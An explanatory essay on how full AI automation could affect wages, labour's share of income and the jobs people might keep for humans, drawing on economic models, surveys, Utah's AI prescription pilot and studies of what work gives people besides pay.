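Wages might even rise. Restrepo extends his model to let AI do scientific research, which makes both people and machines more productive. Suppose compute grows by 10 per cent a year, but new advances are hard enough to find that technology improves by only 5 per cent a year. His formulas then imply that output grows by 15 per cent a year and wages by 5 per cent. Wages would double about every 14 years, but the labour share would still fall towards zero.

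In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Benjamin Jones explains how a worker could earn less and still be able to buy more. When machines make shoes, the price of shoes falls and a shoemaker earns less from an hour's work. But machines make other things too, so the prices she pays also fall. If her earnings drop by half and everything she buys costs a tenth of what it did, she can buy five times as much. Jones therefore sees extreme inequality as the main economic danger of full automation and is less worried that people will become poorer in absolute terms. His argument is much less reassuring about rent than about goods that machines can make in large numbers, because machines cannot make more land in the places where people want to live.

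In today's economy, too, wages can rise while the labour share falls. The average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60 per cent of it, they earn $60 an hour. If automation raises output to $120 an hour and cuts their share to 54 per cent, they earn $64.80.

The US labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) attributes about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, and estimates that a further fall would raise the average wage in all 12 industrialised countries it studied. The equation behind these estimates explains less than a quarter of the variation in the American data it was fitted to, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

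Their result also can't be extended to full automation. They show that, for a given amount of capital per worker, automation raises wages until the labour share falls to a certain level, then lowers them. If the share were zero, the wage would be zero too. Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model only because the economy keeps adding compute, so output per worker grows as fast as the labour share shrinks.

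*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In the paper, AI raises wages and lowers labour's share of income as long as it is a moderately good substitute for workers. If it is too good a substitute, wages fall as well, although output per worker still rises.

So far AI has not visibly reduced the labour share. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argued in a 2026 commentary for Haver Analytics that the share had not fallen since ChatGPT appeared, once it is adjusted for the recent surge in customs duties. That fits with how little of the economy's work AI does now.

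### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. He assumes constant returns to scale, which means that an economy with 1 per cent of the inputs produces 1 per cent of the output. If 1 per cent of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would therefore produce as much as they used to earn.

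If people earned less in the AGI economy than they would in the zone, moving them into the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as efficiently as it can, so no rearrangement can raise output. People in the AGI economy must therefore earn at least as much as they would in the zone. The argument doesn't require the zone to exist, only that people *could* set one up.

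The guarantee covers workers as a group, so translators could lose while nurses gain. It also compares workers with those in an economy that had no compute. Today's workers already have computers, and Thompson and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would make them better off. Wages could fall far below their present level and still be higher than they would have been without computers.

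A more serious problem is that the zone needs land and energy. If AI companies would pay a fortune for the zone's fields, giving them to people who farm in the old way is expensive. The argument then shows only that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources cannot fall, while wages alone still could.

Suppose a community earns $70 in wages and $30 in rent before AGI, and $20 in wages and $150 in rent afterwards. Its total income rises from $100 to $170, as the argument requires, but a tenant who lives on wages loses more than two-thirds of her pay while her rent rises sharply. Restrepo replies that people own the land just as they own their labour, so AGI cannot make them collectively worse off, though many people own no land. He also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would weaken the effect.

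Barnett builds his pessimistic forecast on the same problem. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land, and AI adds to the supply of labour. If investors expand labour and capital together while land stays fixed, each worker has less land to work with, and wages fall. The size of the fall depends on land's share of income. If that share is a tenth, a tenfold expansion of labour and capital lowers wages by about 21 per cent, and a thousandfold expansion halves them.

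Better technology can more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI. He expects them to fall later because technology cannot improve forever. Even at 1 per cent a year, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the very long run, but it does little to support his estimate of a one in three chance of a collapse within 20 years, which depends on how fast AI spreads compared with factories and roads.

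Smith concludes that a shortage affecting only AI, such as a shortage of chips, protects workers because it forces the owners of AI to choose where to use it. A shortage of energy or land affects people too, and the owners of AI might outbid them. When he reissued his essay, he presented it as a case for limiting how much energy and land data centres can use. Such a limit would make the no-AGI zone more realistic, since people would keep some of the resources they need to live and work without machines.

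### Will compute keep growing?

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero only if compute keeps growing. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this growth will be easy to sustain. The performance of ordinary computer processors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they are approaching the same physical limits. Companies have made up the difference partly by spending more. According to Korinek, the compute used to train leading AI models doubled every six months, and spending on it almost tripled each year, a pace that no industry can keep up for long.

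Growth in compute also depends on whether more of it is worth buying. If a machine costs far more than a person for many kinds of work, and its cost falls slowly, firms will not pay for the compute to automate that work, and compute might level off. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

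The money for new data centres also has to come from someone's savings. Edhan and Hellman point out that some of those savings come from wages, which automation may reduce. They use the term "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines and other capital is enough to fund further automation. Before breakaway, automation could run short of money if it cut wages too quickly. Afterwards it no longer depends on workers' savings, so low wages would not slow it down.

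If compute levelled off, the labour share would stop falling. With 100 units of human compute and machine compute stuck at 1,000, workers could keep 9 per cent of income indefinitely. The labour share can also stay above zero if some essential physical work is impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines both cases.

Bara attributes this to physical work needing more compute than mental work, but Restrepo's model already allows each kind of work to require a different amount. Needing more compute only delays automation. In Bara's own example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years, which cuts the labour share to half, and the physical work about 80 years later, in year 92, which cuts it to zero. Workers would keep half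 of all income permanently only if machines could never do some essential physical work, and no known law of physics prevents machines from doing it.

The remaining assumption is that competition makes employers pay people what their work adds to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than their work adds. This would undermine the optimistic results more than the pessimistic ones. Restrepo's cap on wages would still hold, since no employer would pay more for a person than for a machine that does the same work. But the no-AGI zone would protect nobody if the people who wanted to live there had no right to set it up.

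### The last few tasks

Before machines can do everything, the work they cannot do becomes more valuable. Benjamin Jones gives the example of corn, which harvesting machines have made so cheap that farms sell it for about 10 cents a pound. A one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, and most of the difference pays for processing, transport and shops, which still need many people. A machine that is only slightly better than the people it replaces takes their jobs without making anything much cheaper. Jones concludes that workers do best when the machine is vastly better, because prices then fall a lot and buyers can spend the savings on other people's work.

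Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slowest tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit what the whole economy can produce. In their model, making a third of the economy's work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if the rest stayed the same. Even infinitely productive software engineers cannot make up for a shortage of builders. The gain depends on how easily one kind of output can replace another. If replacement were easier than they assume, but still difficult, the gain would be 50 per cent.

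Their model has three possible long-run outcomes:

| Tasks that machines never take over | Share of income going to capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | rises to 100% | explodes |
| A fraction that shrinks towards zero but never gets there | stays near 37% | keeps rising |
| 3% | falls to zero | slows to the rate at which people improve |

In the last row, workers end up with almost all income, because machines make everything else so cheap that almost all spending goes to the few tasks people still do. A difference of 3 per cent of tasks therefore determines whether workers receive almost all income or none. Jones and Tonetti mostly agree with Restrepo. They can seem to disagree because he assumes that AI can do all bottleneck work, which corresponds to their first row. If machines could not do one essential kind of work, his cap would no longer apply to the people who could.

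Workers might not share equally in such a good result. The model treats all workers as interchangeable, so anyone who loses an accounting job can take up one of the remaining tasks. But if those tasks were negotiating business deals and playing professional sports, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples, most former accountants could not do them.

Economic statistics would not show in time which outcome was coming. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at the rate they have since 1950, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than on the present trend. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, the paths separate within a few decades, and with full automation income becomes infinite before 2060. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as meaning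 that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Workers' pay could rise and fall several times before the economy reaches any of these end points. Restrepo compares two paths there. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, machines take over gradually, total wages rise, and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks some abilities, each new ability puts people out of work immediately, and pay can jump up or down.

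Korinek describes simulations in which wages depend heavily on how quickly AI advances. If AI becomes able to do everything within 20 years, wages grow at first, then collapse before full automation. If it takes five years, the collapse begins in the third year. Automation lowers wages by leaving people with fewer tasks, while investment raises them by giving people more equipment for the tasks that remain. Near the end, the effect of automation is stronger. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large part of all work, such as office work, but people always keep some tasks. Wages collapse there too, then recover as investment catches up and labour becomes scarce again.

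Wages can fall from a peak halfway through the transition and still be higher than they were before any automation, so these collapses do not contradict the no-AGI zone. But people plan their lives around the wages they have. In Restrepo's abrupt transition, workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium, because those tasks are essential and no one else can do them. Once AI can do the last of their tasks, they lose the premium and their pay drops to the cost of the compute that can replace them. High and rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from automation, since pay may be highest just before it falls.

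## Which jobs might people keep for humans even if machines do them better?

In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more than the value of the compute that would replace them. That cap assumes that buyers do not care who does the work. Suppose a machine could replace a barista for $10 an hour, but customers will pay a "human premium" of $2 for each coffee made by a person. If she makes 20 coffees an hour, the premium adds $40, so the café can pay her up to $50 an hour before the machine becomes more profitable.

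Work can also stay human because a law or a moral conviction requires it. A preference for human workers keeps them employed only as long as buyers will pay for it, but a law also binds people who would rather use a machine. Someone who prefers a human therapist can pay $150 for an hour with one while her neighbour talks to a machine for $2. If the law bans machine therapists, the neighbour must also pay $150 or go without.

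### Alex Imas's relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that as AI makes goods cheap, people will spend more of their money in what he calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as the goods and services for which a human's involvement is part of the value. His examples include nurses, teachers, childcare workers, personal chefs and live performers.

Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Farms produce more than ever, but people can eat only so much. As they grew richer, they spent more on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in prices. Rich households today also spend differently from poor ones.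 In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year on things machines can make and $10,000 on services from people. If the machine-made things fall to a tenth of their price, the household can buy everything it bought before for $13,000 and have $27,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more services from people, their share of its budget rises from 25 to 59 per cent. If it spends only a tenth, their share rises to 32 per cent.

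Imas expects much of the money to go to people because much of what the rich want is to have something that others lack. A second washing machine is little use to anyone, but people who compare themselves with their neighbours can keep wanting more indefinitely. He claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that labour's share of national income will hold up. He limits the prediction to rich countries, because poorer ones have built their economies on making the goods that AI would make cheap.

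### Will new products take the money instead?

Philip Trammell disagrees about the long run in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), though he begins with a formula that favours human work. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person has and L the amount of human services. Her satisfaction is:

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can give her at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so she could live quite happily without the services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to her, human services take 9 per cent of her spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Human services can therefore come to dominate the economy even if people have only a mild taste for them.

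Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep raising the ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer. If new products raise it from 10 to 100 while K is 5, human services fall from 52 per cent of her spending to 10 per cent. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend almost all their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell also points out that human services take time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machine entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down even free tickets.

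This history is better evidence about singers than about nurses and teachers. Nurses and teachers now receive a much larger share of spending than they did a century ago, but their jobs grew while no machine could do them, so we can't infer from that growth how many patients will want a human nurse when a machine is better.

### Experiments on the human premium

Imas and Kristof Madarasz offered people a product and told them that a random group of others could not get it. This roughly doubled what people were willing to pay. The product was the same, and because everyone was anonymous, nobody could show it off.

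Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. People bid for physical art prints, and the researchers varied how much AI was said to have contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent and of AI-made prints by 21 per cent. These percentages measure only what exclusivity adds, which is one part of the human premium. Art is also a favourable case, since few people care whether something like a tax return is exclusive.

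*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments, with 2,965 participants, in which people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they could not tell it from human work. If buyers pay more for work because it is labeled as human, that premium lasts only as long as they can trust the label. They can see that a violinist on a stage is human, but they may not be able to tell whether a therapist who answers by text message is.

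Imas's main example from business is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save on staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Customers may have missed the human contact, or they may just have wanted better service than too few staff could give.

### Athletes and therapists

Sport is the clearest case of work that people want from other people, because spectators pay to see human effort, which a better machine cannot supply. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any human player, yet people spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs. Trammell, despite his doubts, finds it hard to imagine football turning out differently.

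Therapy is harder to classify because patients also want to get better, and a machine might be best at helping them. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superhuman doctor because it lacked the human touch. He uses these cases to justify assuming that extra compute can make up for that lack.

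The sick child is a persuasive example because her parents care almost entirely about the cure. A therapy patient may also care who is listening. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they knew a message came from AI. Restrepo is in effect betting that AI therapy will improve enough to outweigh the effect of the label. That seems likely for patients who mainly want to sleep again or stop panicking on trains. It is less likely for the widow who wants her counsellor to feel something, since more compute would help her only if it gave the AI feelings.

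Hospitality and live performance could also stay human because replacing them would use more compute than they are worth, an argument that Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, takes from Restrepo's paper.

### How many people could live on it?

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services, almost a third of everyone with a job. But many of them, such as hospital laboratory technicians and restaurant dishwashers, rarely meet a customer, and most of the others have their jobs at least partly because machines cannot do them yet. At the other extreme, Trammell points to arts, entertainment and recreation, which make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, with wages in the sector making up less than 0.6 per cent. The number of people who could live on a human premium is probably between these extremes, but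 nobody has good evidence about where.

Demand for live musicians is not limited to stars. In a conversation published by the American economic research group EIG (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek points out that bars across the country have live bands every night, some of them terrible, even though recordings of the best musicians cost almost nothing. It is less clear how many of those musicians could earn enough to give up their day jobs.

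Customers' time also limits how many of these jobs there can be. If half of all adults worked 35 hours a week in one-to-one services such as massage or tutoring, the average adult would have to spend 17.5 hours a week as a customer. Concerts take even more customer time per worker, since a hundred people listening to a band of five spend 20 hours for every hour a musician plays. Care could employ far more people than music, because small children and frail old people need somebody all day.

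Displaced workers would also compete for the jobs kept for humans, and the human premium wouldn't protect existing workers from human rivals. Suppose a town spends $1 million a year on fitness classes, and its 20 instructors earn $50,000 each. If 20 former accountants retrain as instructors and the town spends no more than before, average pay falls to $25,000.

The town could spend more if AI had made its residents richer. One reader of Imas's essay objected that it assumes the gains will reach most people, which he doubted would happen in the United States. If the money goes to a few thousand owners of data centres, they can hire many personal chefs, but not 50 million.

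### Earning a living by being liked

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier worries that Imas may be right. Collier looks at three groups whose standing depended on their relationships and hardly at all on their work: the courtiers of Versailles and St Petersburg, rich women in an American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s.

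The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, spent much of his life arguing over matters such as which magistrates could wear ceremonial hats in front of dukes. The rich women raised money for operas and hospitals, and some admitted that their fundraising might not have accomplished anything. The West Enders had warm, close families and friendships, but a boy who did too well at school could expect merciless bullying.

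Collier finds that all three groups shut out outsiders and that their members put enormous energy into policing one another's behaviour. If people's dignity comes from belonging to a group, whatever one member does reflects on the rest. In ordinary jobs, people can instead earn a living and some respect from strangers by being good at something. Collier also cites Adam Smith, who thought that friendship became freer once people no longer needed their friends to survive.

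Her examples don't show that a lack of ordinary work caused all this. The West Enders had jobs, and the sociologist who studied them thought their distrust of outsiders was mostly a reasonable response to poverty. Much of Imas's relational sector is also impersonal in the way Collier values. For example, a hospital hires a nurse for her qualifications, and she looks after whoever comes in.

The worry is more serious where customers choose a particular person, such as a personal trainer or private tutor. Their prejudices about looks, accent or race can then affect pay directly, whereas someone who buys a washing machine never meets the people who made it. *At least you're likable*, by Willemyns, mentions the pessimist's version of such a society, a 2016 episode of the TV series *Black Mirror* in which everyone rates everyone else. A society with many separate social circles would be kinder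 than one with a single rating, since a tutor disliked in one circle could find pupils in another.

### Occupations that Americans would close to AI

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults to find out which of 940 occupations they would refuse to hand over to AI, however good it became (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The survey collected 23,570 occupation ratings, or about 25 for each occupation, according to their paper's abstract as reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

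Respondents supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with present AI and 58 per cent with the better, cheaper AI. In 12 per cent, they found automation morally repugnant and rejected it however well AI performed. That leaves about 30 per cent of occupations in between, where even superior AI did not win the public over but the objection was not so absolute. Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7:

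| Occupation | Repugnance at using AI |
|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Nannies and other childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Each occupation had so few ratings that chance could easily have changed the order of the top five, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of more than three points between clergy and file clerks. The 12 per cent is a share of occupations, and those occupations could account for a larger or smaller share of jobs.

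Survey respondents can reject robot childcare without paying for the alternative, and parents might answer differently if a human nursery cost 50 times as much as a machine one. Still, some evidence suggests that people act on such convictions. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of research by de Mello and colleagues, who found that a one standard deviation increase in moral opposition to AI predicted a 42 per cent drop in its use, even when using it would have benefited the person. The opposition came as much as 573 days before the lower use, so these people were probably not just justifying a habit of avoiding AI.

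Moral convictions can also fade over generations. Medieval Christians condemned lending at interest, but most of their descendants accept mortgages. Children who grow up with AI tutors may not share their parents' feelings about machines caring for children.

Protecting the occupations that people feel strongly about keeping for humans would not help the workers who most need protection. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing public resistance to AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of White workers and women. Keeping AI out of them could therefore widen income gaps between classes and races, though it would somewhat narrow the gap between men and women.

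### Judges, elected officials and soldiers

Some arguments for requiring a person in certain public offices do not depend on how people feel about AI. One is that somebody must be accountable. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Sparrow argues that the programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander did not control it, and nobody can punish a machine. He concludes that it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

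A legislature could make commanders or manufacturers liable in advance, much as it makes dog owners liable for bites. This would compensate the victims' families. But it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, because it would be unjust to convict a commander of murder for something she could neither foresee nor prevent.

Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Anyone who wants to seize power by force currently needs thousands of people to cooperate. If machines did the fighting and obeyed every command, a handful of people might be enough.

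Accountability is a weaker reason to keep human judges than it first appears. American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and the main remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal. Courts could also hear appeals against an AI's rulings, and the government could replace an AI that made too many mistakes.

It is harder to say whether an AI could have legitimate authority. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. By that standard, an AI that passed fairer sentences than any human judge would have a good claim to the job. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An elected official can answer that the voters chose her,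 and a judge that elected officials appointed her under a law those officials can change.

But this kind of consent does not clearly exclude machines. Two companies could agree to let an AI settle a dispute, and voters could elect a candidate who promised to do whatever an AI recommended. A burglary defendant has not agreed to any particular judge, human or machine, but a legislature could create AI judges by the same procedure that created human ones. The argument from consent therefore supports letting the public decide and making sure it can change its mind, which would rule out a machine that nobody could remove from office.

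Reserving an office for a person may also preserve very little of the work. If an AI drafts every judgment and the judge has two minutes to read each one, the AI is deciding the cases even though the court still has a human judge. Such offices also make up a small share of employment. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, many part-time, and about 1.3 million people on active military duty, who together are about 1 per cent of the people with jobs.

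### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has loosened a legal barrier to automating medical work. Most American states' laws assume that a licensed human issues every prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's analysis. Early in 2026, Utah allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions without a clinician taking part in real time, but not to issue new ones. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression.

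Human checks were to decrease as the pilot went on. In the second phase, the company would check 10 per cent of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The third phase would rely on random checks. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the programme.

Prescription renewals were a cautious place to start, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Good results would give the company a record to show if it asks for permission to do more. That record can address objections about safety, but it would do little to persuade someone who believes that only a priest should hear a confession.

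Utah is experimenting with an AI that prescribes medication before the question of accountability is settled. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for any problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has yet asked the courts. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI. Quarles notes that some other states have instead passed laws allowing only humans to hold a licence.

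### Could competition override the choice?

Competition can't remove a customer's preference for a person, but it can make that preference expensive by making the machine alternative much cheaper. A parent might pay twice as much for a human tutor, but not a hundred times as much. A law requiring human workers holds up better because it stops every clinic in the country from undercutting the others by using machines. Such a law works best for services that people must buy where they live. A government can require hairdressers to be human, but it would struggle to stop people from seeking counselling from a program that runs abroad.

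Competition between states is most dangerous in war. Trammell lists military spending among the contests in which a country's strength matters only relative to its rivals'. If one army's officers need a minute to approve each strike and the other army's machines need a second, the first army may have to give up human approval or lose. A treaty could remove that pressure, but it would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

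Courts face much less of this pressure. A country that keeps human judges pays more for its courts and waits longer for verdicts, but that does not let its neighbours conquer it. Elected governments are somewhere in between. A cabinet that debates for a month while rival governments use machines to decide in an hour might lose some trade or come off worse in a crisis, and ministers might come to approve whatever their AI recommends without anyone having decided that they should.

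Full automation, where machines do all the work people are now paid for, is therefore partly a choice. A rich country could keep its judges, priests and footballers human for as long as it wanted, at modest cost. Keeping most of today's jobs human would be much harder, because every year the country would have to give up a large part of what AI could produce, while other countries did not.

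## What do people get from work besides income?

One reason to keep jobs for people after machines can do them better is that customers may want a human nurse or judge. Another possible reason is that work benefits workers in ways that the same money without the work would not. Most of the evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, but a few experiments have separated the work from the pay.

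### Marienthal

Marienthal was a factory village about 20 miles from Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929. According to *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families. The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, reports that loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them and had just acquired more books. The main socialist newspaper lost 60 per cent of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930, despite a reduced price for the unemployed. A lighter paper that cost more than twice as much lost only 27 per cent.

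The researchers also watched the main street from a window and timed how fast people walked. More than half of the men walked at about two miles an hour, while more than half of the women walked at three. Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch. When the researchers asked the men to write down what they did each hour, many could not fill the sheet. One man wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for the time between ten and eleven.

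The women still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues call them unpaid rather than unemployed. Many had done their housework late at night after a shift in the mill, but they still wanted to go back to work there. A 29-year-old said the day she could return would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

But the villagers had also become very poor, with some household incomes falling to a quarter of what they had been. The researchers sorted families by attitude and found that the "unbroken" ones had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), the resigned 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. An extra five schillings was enough for a family to cook with sugar instead of saccharine. Attitude may have affected income too. One of the apathetic husbands, for example, got no relief because he had never worked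 regularly. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that money had little to do with the villagers' state of mind.

The relief system also punished activity, since anyone caught doing casual work could lose their payments for a long time. Villagers reported one another to the authorities 28 times in 1930 and 1931. People with a secure income in an automated economy would face neither the hunger nor the informers, so we can't infer from Marienthal how they would spend their days.

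### Jahoda's five benefits

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later developed a theory of what employment provides. Pay is its obvious function. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* lists the five others she identified, which she called "latent" because nobody sets up a factory in order to supply them:

- a time structure for the day, week and year
- regular contact with people outside the family
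- a share in a purpose larger than one's own
- status and identity
- activity that one is required to do.

People can get each of these elsewhere. A choir gives its members a regular schedule, and caring for small children keeps a parent active. Jahoda claimed that a job supplies all five together, whether or not the worker seeks them. *Which theory is best?*, a review of explanations for the link between unemployment and health, describes a study of unemployed men in Brighton in which those with more access to the five had much better psychological well-being. That fits the theory, but men who already felt better may have gone out more, which would have increased their access.

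The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda about why unemployment harms people. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) summarises his view that it takes away their control over their own lives. If he is right, a generous and guaranteed income might repair much of the harm, but if Jahoda is right, people would still lack most of the things on her list. Studies that try to measure how much of the harm comes from lost income have reached opposite conclusions.

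Marienthal has since been the site of a second study. In October 2020 the municipality it belongs to began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for a long time. The jobs were voluntary, and the order in which people started was random. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that taking part improved people's finances and other aspects of their well-being, though not their physical health. They also compared people waiting to start with similar people in other towns, and found that those waiting already had higher well-being and status and felt more included. Time structure and contact with colleagues can't explain gains that came before the first day of work, but the prospect of a wage might, as might the news that the town had a place for them.

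### The refugee-camp experiment

To separate work from pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did this with 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally take ordinary jobs. About 30 per cent of them were women. Each group of five neighbours was assigned at random to work, cash or a control group for eight weeks:

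| | Control | Cash | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 165 | 165 | 415 |
| Pay per week | 50 taka ($0.60) | 450 taka ($5.30) | 450 taka on average |
| What they did for it | short weekly survey | short weekly survey | about three days' work, plus the survey |
| Well-being, compared with control | – | +0.06 | +0.21 |

Four times a day, the workers walked around their part of the camp and used picture sheets, which required no reading, to record what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the data to improve services. The pay was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week.

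The well-being score combines seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The gain from cash was small enough to be chance, while the gain from work was clearly larger than both zero and the gain from cash. Work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. When the study began, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, a result they could not have faked to please the people paying them.

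After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. About 70 per cent would work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, roughly an average refugee's savings, to answer a short survey instead. More than three-quarters still chose the unpaid work, so about 55 per cent of all the workers were willing to give up money to keep working. (The abstract of their *American Economic Review* paper puts this share at 66 per cent.) These were real choices, and nearly everyone who agreed to the extra week completed it.

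The experiment shows much less clearly why the work helped. The work did not noticeably change how people spent their days, and refugees who had been more idle beforehand did not gain more. Some workers received a calendar of their working days in advance, which should have given their weeks more structure, but they felt no better than those who did not. The social side of the job did not seem to matter much either. The best-supported explanation is standing within the family. Men rated their own value to their family higher when they had work and lower when they had only the cash, while women rated theirs higher with either.

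Status therefore has the most support here of Jahoda's five benefits, and it may depend on local ideas about what a man owes his household. The researchers did not vary most of the possible causes separately, so the other four benefits could also have contributed.

The setting also limits what the result implies for richer places. Refugees in the study spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78 per cent screened positive for depression. They could not go to college, start a club with a budget or travel. The job was light and part-time, with a kind employer. Hussam and colleagues warn against extrapolating the size of the effect. But they have shown that money and work are not interchangeable for everyone, even among people who are very short of money.

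### How much work is enough?

The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week. British data suggest that a similar amount is enough for many people there. Kamerāde and colleagues used a survey that followed almost 85,000 people between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health when they had work with the same person's mental health when they did not. The questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 36, with higher scores here meaning better health:

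| Change in score on moving into work | 1–8 hours a week | 36–40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | +1.11 | +1.78 |
| Unemployed women | +0.93 | +1.16 |
| Men not looking for work | +0.38 | +0.64 |
| Women not looking for work | +0.83 | +0.73 |

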